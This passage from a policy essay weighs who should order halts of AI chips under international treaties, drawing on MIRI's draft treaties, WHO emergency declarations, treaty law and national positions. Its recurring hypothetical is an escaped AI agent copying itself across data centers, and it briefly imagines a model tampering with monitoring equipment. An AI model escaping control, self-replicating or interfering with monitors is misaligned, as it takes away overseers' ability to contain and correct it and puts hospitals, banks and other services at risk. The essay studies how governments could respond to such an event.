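A trigger can respond only to what its drafters listed, and it might stop chips over an incident that someone is already handling, like the one at the UK's AI Security Institute in August 2026. An official with discretion could read the institute's report and leave the chips on. The official could also act on an emergency that no treaty mentions, such as a model tampering with the monitoring equipment.

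A council can use judgment too, but its members have to study the evidence and wait for instructions from their capitals. Suppose the escaped agent in the four-country case has ten copies when the company reports it, and the number doubles every six hours. An official who orders a halt after six hours has 20 copies to stop, while a council that votes after two days has 2,560.

Supporters of a strong executive would therefore let a named official or technical body order a short halt, which would lapse unless the member states confirmed it. If the halt lasted 72 hours and a council of twenty could extend it by simple majority, the two convinced governments would have three days to find nine allies. An ordinary vote would require the same nine, but the agent would spread while the two governments looked for them. The doubting governments would lose three days at most, and they would not have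 to act to end the halt, whereas under a reverse vote they would have to vote it down.

### Thirty days in MIRI's drafts

MIRI's two draft treaties contain a thirty-day emergency clause of this kind, which lets the Director-General act immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The clause covers the limits on training runs, the size at which operators must declare a chip cluster, and the boundaries of restricted research.

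Lowering the limit can halt training that is already under way. If the Director-General cut the limit from 10²⁴ operations to 10²³, a developer halfway through a run of 5 × 10²³ would have to stop. The Director-General might have little time to act. The drafts measure computing capacity against Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform 990 trillion operations per second. At full speed, 1,600 of these chips would complete 10²⁴ operations in about a week, so a run of that size would finish before a council that took two weeks to agree could stop it.

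The drafts differ on who must confirm the change after thirty days. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a majority of the members voting on the fifteen-seat Council is enough, and a tie counts as a rejection. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, either the United States or China can end the change on day thirty by withholding its consent. The change might not last even that long, because either country can veto the technical body's rapid decisions, with no clear exception for emergencies. The United States could perhaps cancel a new limit an hour after the Director-General announced it.

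Both versions of the emergency clause have the same two gaps. They cover changes in either direction, so a Director-General could in theory loosen a limit by citing a security risk. They also leave open whether the Director-General may reissue a change that has lapsed. If reissuing is allowed, a dozen consecutive orders could keep a limit in place for almost a year without a vote.

The technical body has a separate power to pause the training runs it monitors. A pause does not expire and needs no confirmation, so the body that orders it also decides when it ends. A government that discovers a run above the limit must stop it, and the developer can resume only with the technical body's approval.

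Both powers apply only to the development of new models, so neither can shut down AI chips in general. Drafters could extend the emergency clause to running models, such as the escaped agent, but they would probably have to shorten its thirty-day period, because a developer can survive a thirty-day delay in training far more easily than a country can survive thirty days without its payment systems.

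### A network of safety institutes

Another proposal would give the first decision to specialists in several countries. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would require audits of every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Government AI safety institutes, such as Britain's, would examine each model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. The network of institutes would have the authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

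The institutes would mainly have the authority to judge whether a risk is unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues leave final responsibility for enforcement with the states, which would have to make sure that the developer stopped. A host state that disagreed with the institutes' finding could therefore delay, as it could with any stop order.

It is also unclear which institute's judgment would count. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own country, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. An American institute would then judge American models, and foreign governments might not trust it to order a pause that hurt American companies.

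The standard of proof is uncertain too. The institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the states have to pause it only if the institutes determine that it does. Many models could meet neither condition, since tests cannot currently certify a system as safe, according to Britain's institute. Pausing models in cases of doubt might stop nearly every model above the threshold, while allowing them might mean that the institutes hardly ever use their power.

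The researcher Luca Righetti suggests working backward from the evidence that would persuade policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether a model could help non-experts make a biological weapon. Nobody could run such a trial during an emergency, but an official who already had the results would find it easier to get a halt confirmed.

### How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

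The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has given its Director-General a similar role since 2007. Under the International Health Regulations, the Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting the country where the outbreak is. If the two still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General can go ahead after hearing a committee of experts. The committee only advises, and the Director-General makes the final decision, as Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen (2014) point out in *WHO decides on the exception?* In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although committee members opposed it nine to six.

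The rules thus allow a quick decision, but in West Africa in 2014 the decision came late. Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola in March. In early June, WHO staff discussed declaring an emergency, but an internal memo warned that the affected countries might see a declaration as a hostile act. Officials also worried that it could damage those countries' economies and disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. Later that month, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said that the epidemic was out of control. Director-General Margaret Chan convened the committee on August 6 and declared the emergency on August 8, by which time more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000.

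The delay in January 2020 was shorter. The committee met on January 22 and 23 to discuss the new coronavirus in China and was divided. Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency, partly because the rules allowed no intermediate level of alert. Tedros waited until January 30 to declare one. By then, confirmed cases had risen from under 600 to nearly 8,000, and the virus was spreading from person to person in several countries outside China.

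These cases weaken the argument that one official will act faster than a council. Chan had the power to act in June 2014, and the governments her staff feared offending were among the poorest in the world. An official considering a chip halt in the United States or China would have much more to fear. The 2020 case also suggests that the official should have smaller options, such as disconnecting one cluster for an hour. WHO's members later rejected a proposal for an early alert below the level of an emergency and instead added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency."

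A WHO emergency declaration has little legal force. It allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, but these are non-binding and each state decides its own response, as Britain's public health minister, Ashley Dalton, told Parliament in *International Health Regulations amendments* (2025). An independent panel called February 2020 a lost month because so many governments waited to see what would happen.

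But governments can attach consequences to a declaration in advance. Before the 2009 swine flu outbreak, 22 European governments had agreed to buy vaccines if a pandemic was declared. According to Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, WHO's pandemic alert that June directly activated eleven of these agreements. The states in a chip treaty could likewise pass laws requiring operators to shut down their chips when the official declares an emergency, so the official would not need to control the chips directly.

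The reaction to WHO's latest rules shows how sensitive governments are about such powers. The amendments that created the "pandemic emergency" category took effect for most members on September 19, 2025. They bind every member that does not object in time. Eleven states rejected them, although they give WHO no new powers, according to South Centre (2025), a policy organization of developing countries. Seven of the eleven, mostly European countries, said they first needed their parliaments' approval. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, seem to have had political reasons.

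The United States, which had already given notice that it would leave WHO, rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations on July 18 (New India Abroad, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*, 2025). Health Secretary Robert Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the amendments risked undermining the country's "sovereign right to determine our own health policy" (9colonne, *WHO USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations*). If the United States objects this strongly to an official who can only give advice about disease, it would presumably object far more to one who could switch off its data centers.

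### How emergency powers grow and shrink

WHO used emergency powers before its members granted them. In April 2003, during an outbreak of the lung disease SARS, it advised travelers to avoid Hong Kong and the Chinese province of Guangdong, and later other places, including parts of Canada. It had no mandate for this, and China objected fiercely. The political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen, in *International authority and the emergency problematique* (2019), calls this an "authority leap," in which an organization suddenly takes on new powers and justifies them as necessary. SARS killed 774 of the 8,096 people known to have caught it and was under control within months. Most governments considered WHO's response a success, and in 2005 they wrote its emergency powers into the regulations.

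Kreuder-Sonnen argues that powers gained in this way tend to become permanent. An international organization can rarely gain them unless the most powerful states consent, at least tacitly, and those states then have little reason to take them back. Reversing them usually requires a large majority, and each use sets a precedent for the next. But Kreuder-Sonnen chose the cases to show that this happens, so we can't infer from them how often it does.

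International bodies' emergency powers sometimes shrink. *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, Kreuder-Sonnen's summary in E-International Relations of a book on the subject, compares two of the UN Security Council's responses to the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Council imposed general anti-terrorism laws on every state, and it blacklisted individual suspects without a way to appeal. It kept its new lawmaking power, but after years of criticism, including from courts, it had to give suspects more protection. The WHO also had to accept limits on its authority after its handling of swine flu.

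Kreuder-Sonnen attributes the difference to whether people found the measures proportionate. An emergency power is more likely to survive if the danger still seems serious, the measures seem to have worked, and they did not violate widely recognized individual rights.

The first global chip halt would be hard to defend in a later review even if it worked. A necessary halt and a needless one can look the same afterwards, because no disaster follows either. WHO got credit for its response to SARS partly because the disease had killed almost one in ten of the people known to have caught it, so the danger of a wider outbreak was obvious. Swine flu turned out to be mild, and critics accused WHO of overreacting. An official who halted chips would need equally clear evidence of the danger, such as logs showing what the AI agent had been trying to do.

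Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen also warn of an "emergency trap," in which an organization that has emergency powers can declare the next emergency more easily and has more reason to. Their main example is again swine flu. In May 2009, WHO removed severity from its description of a pandemic, and in June it declared swine flu a pandemic. It kept most of its expert advisers' names secret until the emergency was over, when some turned out to have ties to drug companies.

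The later record only partly supports this worry. WHO declared seven more emergencies between 2010 and 2024, but it acted too late on Ebola, perhaps partly because it had been criticized over swine flu. If so, the review that was meant to prevent needless alarms also contributed to that delay.

Emergency powers also don't settle who pays. Völkerrechtsblog's *The limits of emergency mechanisms* (2014), a reply to Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen published about three weeks after the Ebola declaration, agreed with them that crisis mechanisms can't resolve underlying questions of distribution. An official could stop a data center within an hour, but the member states would still have to decide who should compensate the hospitals and banks that relied on it.

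### Limits on the official

The main safeguard is an expiry date, but it is a weak one if the official can renew the order. WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. The polio emergency that WHO declared in May 2014 was still in force in 2025.

| Emergency measure | How long it lasts | Who can keep it going |
|---|---|---|
| Changed limits in MIRI's fifteen-seat draft | Thirty days | A majority of the Council members voting |
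| Changed limits in MIRI's two-member draft | Thirty days, or possibly until a veto | The United States and China together |
| Training pause in both MIRI drafts | No fixed limit | The technical body, subject to a veto in the two-member draft |
| WHO's temporary recommendations | Three months | The Director-General, after hearing the expert committee |

A ban on repeating an order for the same incident would help, but the official could get around it by describing an old danger as a new one. Drafters could also cap the total time the official can keep chips off, for example at 72 hours per incident and ten days in any year. Only the member states could extend a halt beyond those limits.

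Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen recommend that one party decide whether an emergency exists and another choose the measures. WHO's Director-General does both. In a chip treaty, a technical panel could certify the emergency, and the official could then choose the narrowest halt that would deal with it. Certification would take some time, so drafters might require it only for halts that affected more than a few data centers.

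The official should also have to publish an explanation within a day or so, covering the evidence, the machines affected, the names of any advisers and why a narrower order would not have been enough. The official could give the member states in confidence any details that might help an attacker or reveal a company's secrets. The members would need most of this information anyway to decide whether to confirm the halt.

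Member states can remove a Director-General who abuses the power, but this might be difficult. Recall takes a two-thirds majority in MIRI's fifteen-seat draft, and the agreement of both the United States and China in the two-member draft. If the two countries could not agree on a successor, the post might be empty when an emergency began. Member states should probably reserve recall for bad faith or gross negligence. An official who expected to be fired over every halt that proved unnecessary would wait too long, as WHO did with Ebola.

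If the halt expires automatically, the chips can restart without a vote. This protects the host state, but it could also release the agent. Suppose inspectors find copies of the agent on forty machines during the 72 hours, but only ten of the twenty council members vote to extend the halt, one vote too few. Every data center then comes back online, including those forty machines. The treaty could require any machine on which inspectors found a copy to stay off until they certified that it was clean. A doubting government might accept that, since the rest of its data centers would still restart on time.

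## The case for leaving the decision to each state

Some governments would reject even a 72-hour halt if the order came from outside. AI chips now help run hospitals, banks, ministries and armed forces, so anyone who can halt the chips can shut down much of the state. On this view, only the host government should give the order. It knows which buildings run the payment system, while an international official might know that a data center holds copies of the escaped agent but not that it also schedules surgery. The host government's own voters can also remove it if an ambulance service goes down.

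National control also limits the effect of a single error. If one international body misreads the company's logs, chips stop in every member state, but if each government reads the logs separately, some will probably notice the mistake and leave their chips on.

### The H20 dispute

China has already treated a possible foreign off-switch in a chip as a security threat. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and demanded that it explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers to stay within American export limits, and the chip may never have had an off-switch.

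Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the two main reasons the regulator gave. American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and American AI experts had said that the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. The regulator appears to have published no example of anyone tracking or disabling an H20.

Nvidia denied having any such features. The following month, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argued that no chip should have a kill switch. Its processors are used in MRI machines, air-traffic radar systems and data centers, and it said a built-in switch would give hackers a single point to attack. It compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device with built-in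 government access, in which researchers found basic security flaws.

Nvidia wanted to keep selling chips in China, so it had a commercial reason to say this. Its main complaint was about controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, and a treaty could address that by disclosing the switch and asking each government to consent to it. But the security argument would still apply, because a hacker who stole the signing keys could use them whatever the governments had agreed.

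Within weeks, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. They also wanted to build up China's own chipmakers, so it is hard to tell how much the fear of a remote shutdown mattered.

China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework, and Premier Li Qiang had proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI five days before the summons, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Because China has a veto in the Security Council, its position fits a great-power veto at least as well as it fits national control.

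### What Washington rejects and what it has done

The United States objects to international control of AI more broadly. In September 2025, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that his government totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI," as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports. He wanted countries to keep control of their own AI policies and work with like-minded partners, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*.

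That position hardly changed during 2026. Kratsios repeated it in New Delhi in February (SpaceDaily, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). On September 22, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). In November, he again opposed global rules in Shenzhen (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Washington did become more willing to talk to Beijing, which led to the incident channel agreed in September. The administration will discuss an emergency with another government, but it won't accept orders from an international body.

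Yet in June the same administration had shown that one country's order can affect users in others. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Harvard Law Review describes how a secret letter, sent without warning, in effect withdrew a technology worldwide. Users in allied countries lost access until the government lifted the controls on July 1, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026).

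The order didn't stop any chips, so a British data center could have kept every processor running and still lost access to the models. Leaving the decision to each state would protect a host from being told to switch off, but not from a foreign supplier withdrawing a service. Most countries currently control only their own territory, while Washington can also act through companies that serve the whole world.

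The Surrey analysis, by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, recommends running advanced models locally as protection against a "foreign kill switch," and negotiating guarantees of access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. It also warns of a repeat of what happened with satellite navigation, where the possibility that the United States might deny others the GPS signal was enough to make Europe, Russia and China pay for their own systems. Fear of a chip halt could likewise lead states to build chips that a rival couldn't switch off, and an international body probably couldn't switch them off either.

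### Europe, Britain and the smaller hosts

After a dispute over one email account, Europeans grew more worried that services could be cut off from abroad. In February 2025, the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's case against Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged that the sanctioned official had been disconnected. Later that year, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

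The incident was tiny compared with a chip halt, and the two sides described it differently, but it mattered because an American decision had disrupted the work of an institution in the Netherlands that the Dutch government supports. French President Emmanuel Macron told the UN in September 2026 that every region should have its own computing power and be able to check the systems it uses, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also wanted more independent scrutiny of AI, so his position would be compatible with an international inspectorate.

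The British government has refused a kill switch for a different reason. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment that would let a minister turn off data centers or AI systems posing a "catastrophic risk," Computer Weekly reported. The Cabinet Office replied on September 11 that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, as quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

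Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds made a similar point on December 6 about a law to slow frontier AI. He said Britain could lose access to the best models under such a law, and that no one country could pass it "in its own regard" (Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). Both answers are arguments that national control wouldn't work for a country in Britain's position, not defenses of it. That is closer to an argument for an international halt, although the government has not drawn that conclusion.

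States that host or rent chips but build few leading models have mostly talked about getting more chips. At the summit in Barbados in November, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed shared regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua. Building Africa's own AI capabilities is also one of the main aims of the African Union's 2024 strategy. Few of these governments appear to have said who should be able to switch the chips off. A regional pool would make that question harder, because if the island hosting the chips shut them down, its neighbors would lose their services too.

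In July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, and Microsoft then cut off the company's email and other services. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The sanctions had no legal force in India, but they still disrupted an Indian company through its American supplier.

A Gulf state may not want full control over the data centers it hosts. A draft law that Saudi Arabia published in April 2025 would let a foreign government run a data center on Saudi soil under that government's own law, rather like an embassy. Unless the two governments agreed otherwise, Saudi officials might have no right to turn off the chips. A treaty that leaves the decision to "the host state" would have to specify which of the two governments that means.

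### Separating the objections

These governments and companies are objecting to several different things, and only some of the objections require national control.

The most basic objection is loss of control. A government may refuse to let outsiders shut down its hospitals even if it trusts their judgment and expects full compensation. A shorter halt or a better panel would reduce the harm, but outsiders would still hold the power, so only a right to refuse fully answers the objection.

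Espionage and sabotage are objections to how a halt is verified and enforced. Inspectors who check what a data center is running could learn military or commercial secrets, and a thief with the keys to a global off-switch could disable chips in every country that had installed it. Sending the order through the host government creates much less of this risk, because only people already in the building can cut the power. A state could therefore accept majority voting on halts while refusing to install a remote switch.

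A halt would also burden states unequally. A country with a hundred data centers could move its payment systems into a few of them before shutting down the rest, but a country with only one couldn't. For a pause in training, the members could give each state a quota, such as a tenth of its capacity, and let it choose which machines to keep on. That would be fairer, but it wouldn't work against an escaped agent, since a government might unknowingly keep the infected machines running.

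A rival could also use a halt as a pretext, as China feared it might with the H20. The June order to Anthropic cited national security, and foreign users had no way to check the reasons. A host that decided for itself could insist on seeing the evidence before acting. But it could also use a pretext of its own, calling the evidence weak to protect its own companies, and other states would have just as much trouble proving bad faith.

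The last objection is that nobody would pay for the economic damage a halt would do. This is mostly a question of money, and a treaty could deal with it without giving any state a veto.

### National halts with shared warnings

Instead of relying on an international order, each government could keep the power to shut down the AI chips in its country and warn the others before using it. Each would need a domestic law that allowed a quick shutdown, an office staffed around the clock, and an up-to-date list of the country's data centers and their operators. A government that discovered an escaped AI agent would send the others its evidence and propose a time for the shutdown. Each would then decide for itself, and any government that refused would have to tell the rest at once so that they could protect their networks.

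Nuclear safety already has a warning system like this. In April 1986, the Soviet Union kept quiet about the Chernobyl accident for more than two days, until after Swedish monitors detected the radiation. That September, governments adopted a convention requiring a country to warn others immediately of an accident that could send dangerous radiation across its borders, though each state still decides how to respond.

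National decisions can also spread quickly without a treaty. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, the second crash of that model in less than five months. China grounded the model the next day, and Britain and the European Union followed on March 12. The United States, where Boeing builds the plane, did not ground it until March 13. No international body had to vote, and the more cautious governments did not have to wait for the United States, which had the most at stake.

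Aviation is an easier case, though, because a country can protect itself from a dangerous plane by closing its airspace to it, even if its neighbors keep flying the plane. If it turns off its own AI chips, it can still be attacked over the internet by AI running on chips abroad.

### When a host refuses, can't act or is slow

In the four-country case, national control lets the two convinced governments act at once and leaves the two doubting governments free to refuse. Suppose that the copies are spread evenly and double every six hours. The convinced governments remove every copy in their own countries, but they restart their machines without fixing the weakness that let the agent in. If a fraction f of the copies survives abroad, the time those survivors need to grow back to the original number is

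T = 6 × log₂(1/f) hours.

If two of the four countries refuse, half the copies survive and the halt delays the agent by six hours. If one refuses, the delay is twelve hours. Even if only 1% of the copies survived, the agent would recover in about 40 hours. Fixing the weakness while the chips are off would therefore be worth much more than a longer halt. Governments can fix it separately if the company shares what it knows.

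A host may also be willing to shut a system down but unable to do so. Its officials may not know which machines hold the copies, or the company that controls them may be abroad. A-Team Insight notes that a domestic shutdown order may reach only one part of a system, while its backup or controls are in another country. Governments could agree beforehand to send technicians when a host asks for help, leaving the final decision to the host.

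Slowness is harder for outsiders to fix. If the agent's copies double every six hours, a government that takes a day longer than the others gives the copies on its territory time to multiply sixteenfold. A hotline can speed up the warning, but it can't make a cabinet meet or a court approve an order. The convinced governments could meanwhile block internet traffic from the slow country's data centers, but this would disrupt everyone else who used them.

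Training can move across borders too. A saved copy of a half-trained model with a trillion parameters might take up 14 terabytes, including the data needed to resume training. A developer could send it abroad in about 19 minutes over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, but finding tens of thousands of free chips there would take much longer. Coordinated national halts could therefore work fairly well against the largest training runs as long as a few countries have most of the world's AI chips, because their governments could together stop most of the work. Halts would be less effective against smaller runs, which could move to many more places, and least effective against an agent that could run almost anywhere.

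### Exemptions for military and life-critical chips

Exemptions might persuade some governments to accept a halt order from an international body. A treaty could permanently exempt chips that armed forces use or that keep patients alive, and let a council decide about the rest. How much these exemptions would weaken a halt depends on its purpose.

| Exempt chips | Cost to a halt on training | Cost to a halt on an escaped agent |
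|---|---|---|
| Military chips | Small for a few days, but large over months, because a secret program could continue | Small if the chips have no internet connection, but outsiders can't check |
| Processors inside scanners and other machines | Almost none | Small, provided they can't run the agent |
| Registered machines that run hospitals and emergency services | Small if the members limit their number | Copies could survive there until inspectors clean the machines |
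| Whole data centers that serve hospitals among other customers | Very large, since most big clusters might qualify | Very large |

The military exemption is the most dangerous one in a long halt. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. About 29,000 of these chips could complete 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, a hundred times the limit in MIRI's two-member draft. A country with a million such chips would need to exempt only 3% of them. In a three-day halt, the same 29,000 chips would complete 3% of those operations, so a military exemption would matter much less.

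Drafters might limit an exemption for military chips by borrowing from the rules for nuclear inspections. Under the standard safeguards agreement, a state without nuclear weapons can withdraw material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel. It has to tell the inspectors how much it is withdrawing, promise not to use the material for weapons, and return it to inspection afterwards. A chip treaty could similarly require each state to declare how many military chips it has, without revealing what it uses them for. The other members would still have to trust that the declaration was complete.

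It would be better to exempt a hospital's life-critical computing than the whole hospital. Before any emergency, operators could move life-critical services onto registered machines, with limits on how many chips could work together and which outside addresses they could contact. These limits would make the machines poorly suited to training a model and harder for an escaped agent to leave. Smaller countries would need money and spare chips to do this.

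Companies and governments would try to stretch any exemption. When the Security Council let Iraq sell oil in the 1990s to pay for food and medicine, Saddam Hussein's government collected about $1.8 billion in illegal surcharges and kickbacks from companies in the program, according to the UN's inquiry. A data center operator could likewise take on a small hospital as a customer and then claim that all of the center's chips had to keep running.

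### Paying for a halt

Exemptions would not cover most of the businesses that depend on AI chips, and existing international law offers them little help. Article 50 of the UN Charter gives a state the right to consult the Security Council about a solution if carrying out the Council's measures against another state causes it special economic problems. Twenty-one states used that right after the trade ban on Iraq in 1990. The Council's sanctions committee asked other governments to help these states, but it had no fund of its own to pay them from.

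A chip treaty could set up a compensation fund in advance. If the members bought $500 billion of AI chips a year and paid a 0.2% levy on them, the fund would collect $1 billion a year. A three-day halt that cost each of four host states $300 million a day would cost $3.6 billion in total, which the fund could cover in its fourth year. A worldwide halt lasting months would cost far more than the fund could cover.

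The fund should pay hospitals and banks for their losses whether or not the halt turned out to be necessary. If it paid only for mistaken halts, host states would have a reason to hide evidence that the danger was real. The company whose carelessness let the agent escape should get nothing, since paying it would reward bad security.

Compensation could also help under national control. In the four-country case, the two convinced governments could offer to cover the doubters' losses, which would come to $1.8 billion over three days on the same figures. A government that was unsure about the logs might accept, because it would no longer bear the cost of a mistake. But once governments expected such offers, some would have a reason to feign doubt.

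## Whether a state's advance consent can make a halt legitimate

A government that keeps the decision for itself can judge each halt when it comes. Under the four international rules, a government consents once, by treaty, and may later have to shut down data centers it wants to keep running. Supporters of these rules argue that signing such a treaty does not reduce a state's sovereignty, because the ability to make binding promises is part of sovereignty.

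Those who think advance consent can make a halt legitimate can cite the 1923 *Wimbledon* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. In 1921, German officials had refused to let the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship chartered by a French company, carry munitions bound for Poland through the Kiel Canal. Germany had agreed in the Treaty of Versailles to keep the canal open to the ships of every country it was at peace with, but it argued that no treaty could take away its right to stay neutral in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia. The court ruled against Germany by nine votes to three and ordered it to pay compensation. The judges called the right to enter into international commitments "an attribute of State sovereignty."

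They also said they would read a limit on sovereignty narrowly where a treaty was unclear. A host state could use this rule to resist a halt. For example, if the treaty let a council stop "training," a court might not let the council stop a model that was already running.

A state that joins a chip council doesn't know which of its data centers the other members may vote to stop, or on what evidence, whereas Germany knew in 1919 that it would have to let ships through the Kiel Canal. The law allows such open-ended promises, and UN members made one when they agreed to obey the Security Council. But the more open-ended the promise, the less a state's signature shows about whether it would accept a particular order.

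### Pressure, amendment and withdrawal

Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles because the Allies threatened to invade if it refused. A treaty obtained that way would be void today under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which invalidates a state's consent if it was obtained by an unlawful threat or use of force. Nineteen states tried to extend the article to economic pressure, but the conference settled for a declaration condemning such pressure, so it does not invalidate consent under the article.

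Members of a chip treaty could therefore refuse to sell AI chips to a country until it joined, and its consent would still be valid, but it would not be valid if they had obtained it by threatening to bomb the country's data centers. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the parties promise to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to prevent the development of superintelligence in countries outside the treaty. If those measures included threats of unlawful strikes, a state that had joined to avoid them could later argue that it had never validly consented.

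Economic pressure still weakens the moral force of consent. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, argue that a weak democracy's participation in the World Trade Organization is "hardly voluntary" because staying out would cost it so much. However, Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, allows that an institution can have some legitimacy because of the good it does, even without a free and fair agreement behind it.

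Giving members something in return would also help. The International Atomic Energy Agency rests on a bargain in which states gained access to peaceful nuclear technology and accepted checks on its use. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) proposes an AI agency on the same model. If a small state were offered computing capacity in exchange for accepting halts, it would still be under pressure, but it would have a gain to weigh against the risk.

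A state's consent can also become outdated when the members change the rule. Suppose a state joins a council of twenty that needs fourteen votes for a halt and can't keep chips off for more than 72 hours. Ten years later, two-thirds of the members lower the threshold to six votes and remove the time limit. Normally an amendment binds only the states that accept it, but a treaty can provide otherwise. Amendments to the UN Charter bind every member once two-thirds of them, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified. If the chip treaty worked like this, the state would be bound by a rule it might not have accepted when it joined.

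*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines an alternative, a framework convention on AI, in which states first agree on loosely worded obligations and then specify them in later protocols. If each protocol applied only to the states that ratified it, no state would be bound by a halt rule it had rejected. But a state could then join the convention for its benefits and stay out of the protocol on halts. As a compromise, a majority could adjust technical limits, while changes to the voting threshold or the maximum length of a halt would require each state's own acceptance.

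Withdrawal causes the opposite problem, because a host could leave just before an order it expected to dislike. In January 2003, North Korea similarly announced that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea said it had already given all but one day of that in 1993, before suspending its earlier withdrawal. The other parties never agreed on whether this was valid, and in October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear weapon.

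A one-year notice period would prevent a government from giving notice of withdrawal at the start of a 100-day training run and leaving the treaty before the run ended. The treaty should also keep a departing state bound by orders about incidents that began before it left. These rules would bind a state after it had tried to withdraw its consent, but only for a limited time and on terms it knew when it joined.

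In 2011, Buchanan and Keohane's *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* proposed that a fragile democracy could authorize chosen states in advance to send troops if, for example, a coup overthrew its government. A legitimate government could revoke the authorization at will, but coup leaders could not. Buchanan and Keohane thought most states would see anything stricter as incompatible with sovereignty. The right to revoke works in their scheme because the government giving consent wants the help. In a chip halt, that government may be the one resisting, so a right to revoke at will would leave the halt under national control.

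The African Union has tried advance consent without such an exit. Its founding treaty lets it intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In December 2015, its Peace and Security Council authorized 5,000 troops for Burundi and threatened to seek the use of this power if the government refused them. President Pierre Nkurunziza said that Burundians would fight the troops, and a month later the other African leaders decided not to send them without Burundi's agreement, even though the treaty gave them a lawful way to do so. If AI chips had built-in locks, the states that had consented to a halt in advance would not have to decide whether to enforce it against a government that objected.

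### Chips in states outside the treaty

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not agreed to it. If eighteen countries in a council of twenty voted for a worldwide halt, a country outside the treaty could lawfully leave its chips on. The members also can't give themselves rights against outsiders by agreement, so if disabling an outsider's data center was unlawful before they signed, it is still unlawful afterwards. The main exception is a binding Security Council order, which applies to all UN members.

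The members can still act within their own powers. They can stop selling chips to the outsider, cut off its access to cloud services, and order their own companies to switch off machines those companies own abroad. The last measure could matter a great deal because American companies own so much computing power.

But host governments may object to such orders applying in their territory. In 1982, the United States tried to stop foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments called this unlawful, and some ordered companies to honor their contracts. The United States lifted the restrictions that November.

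A seller could also make an off-switch a disclosed condition of sale, as Mia Mottley suggested for foreign models. A company that bought the chips would then have agreed to the switch, but its government would have agreed only if it had approved the imports on those terms.

### Shutting down chips without consent

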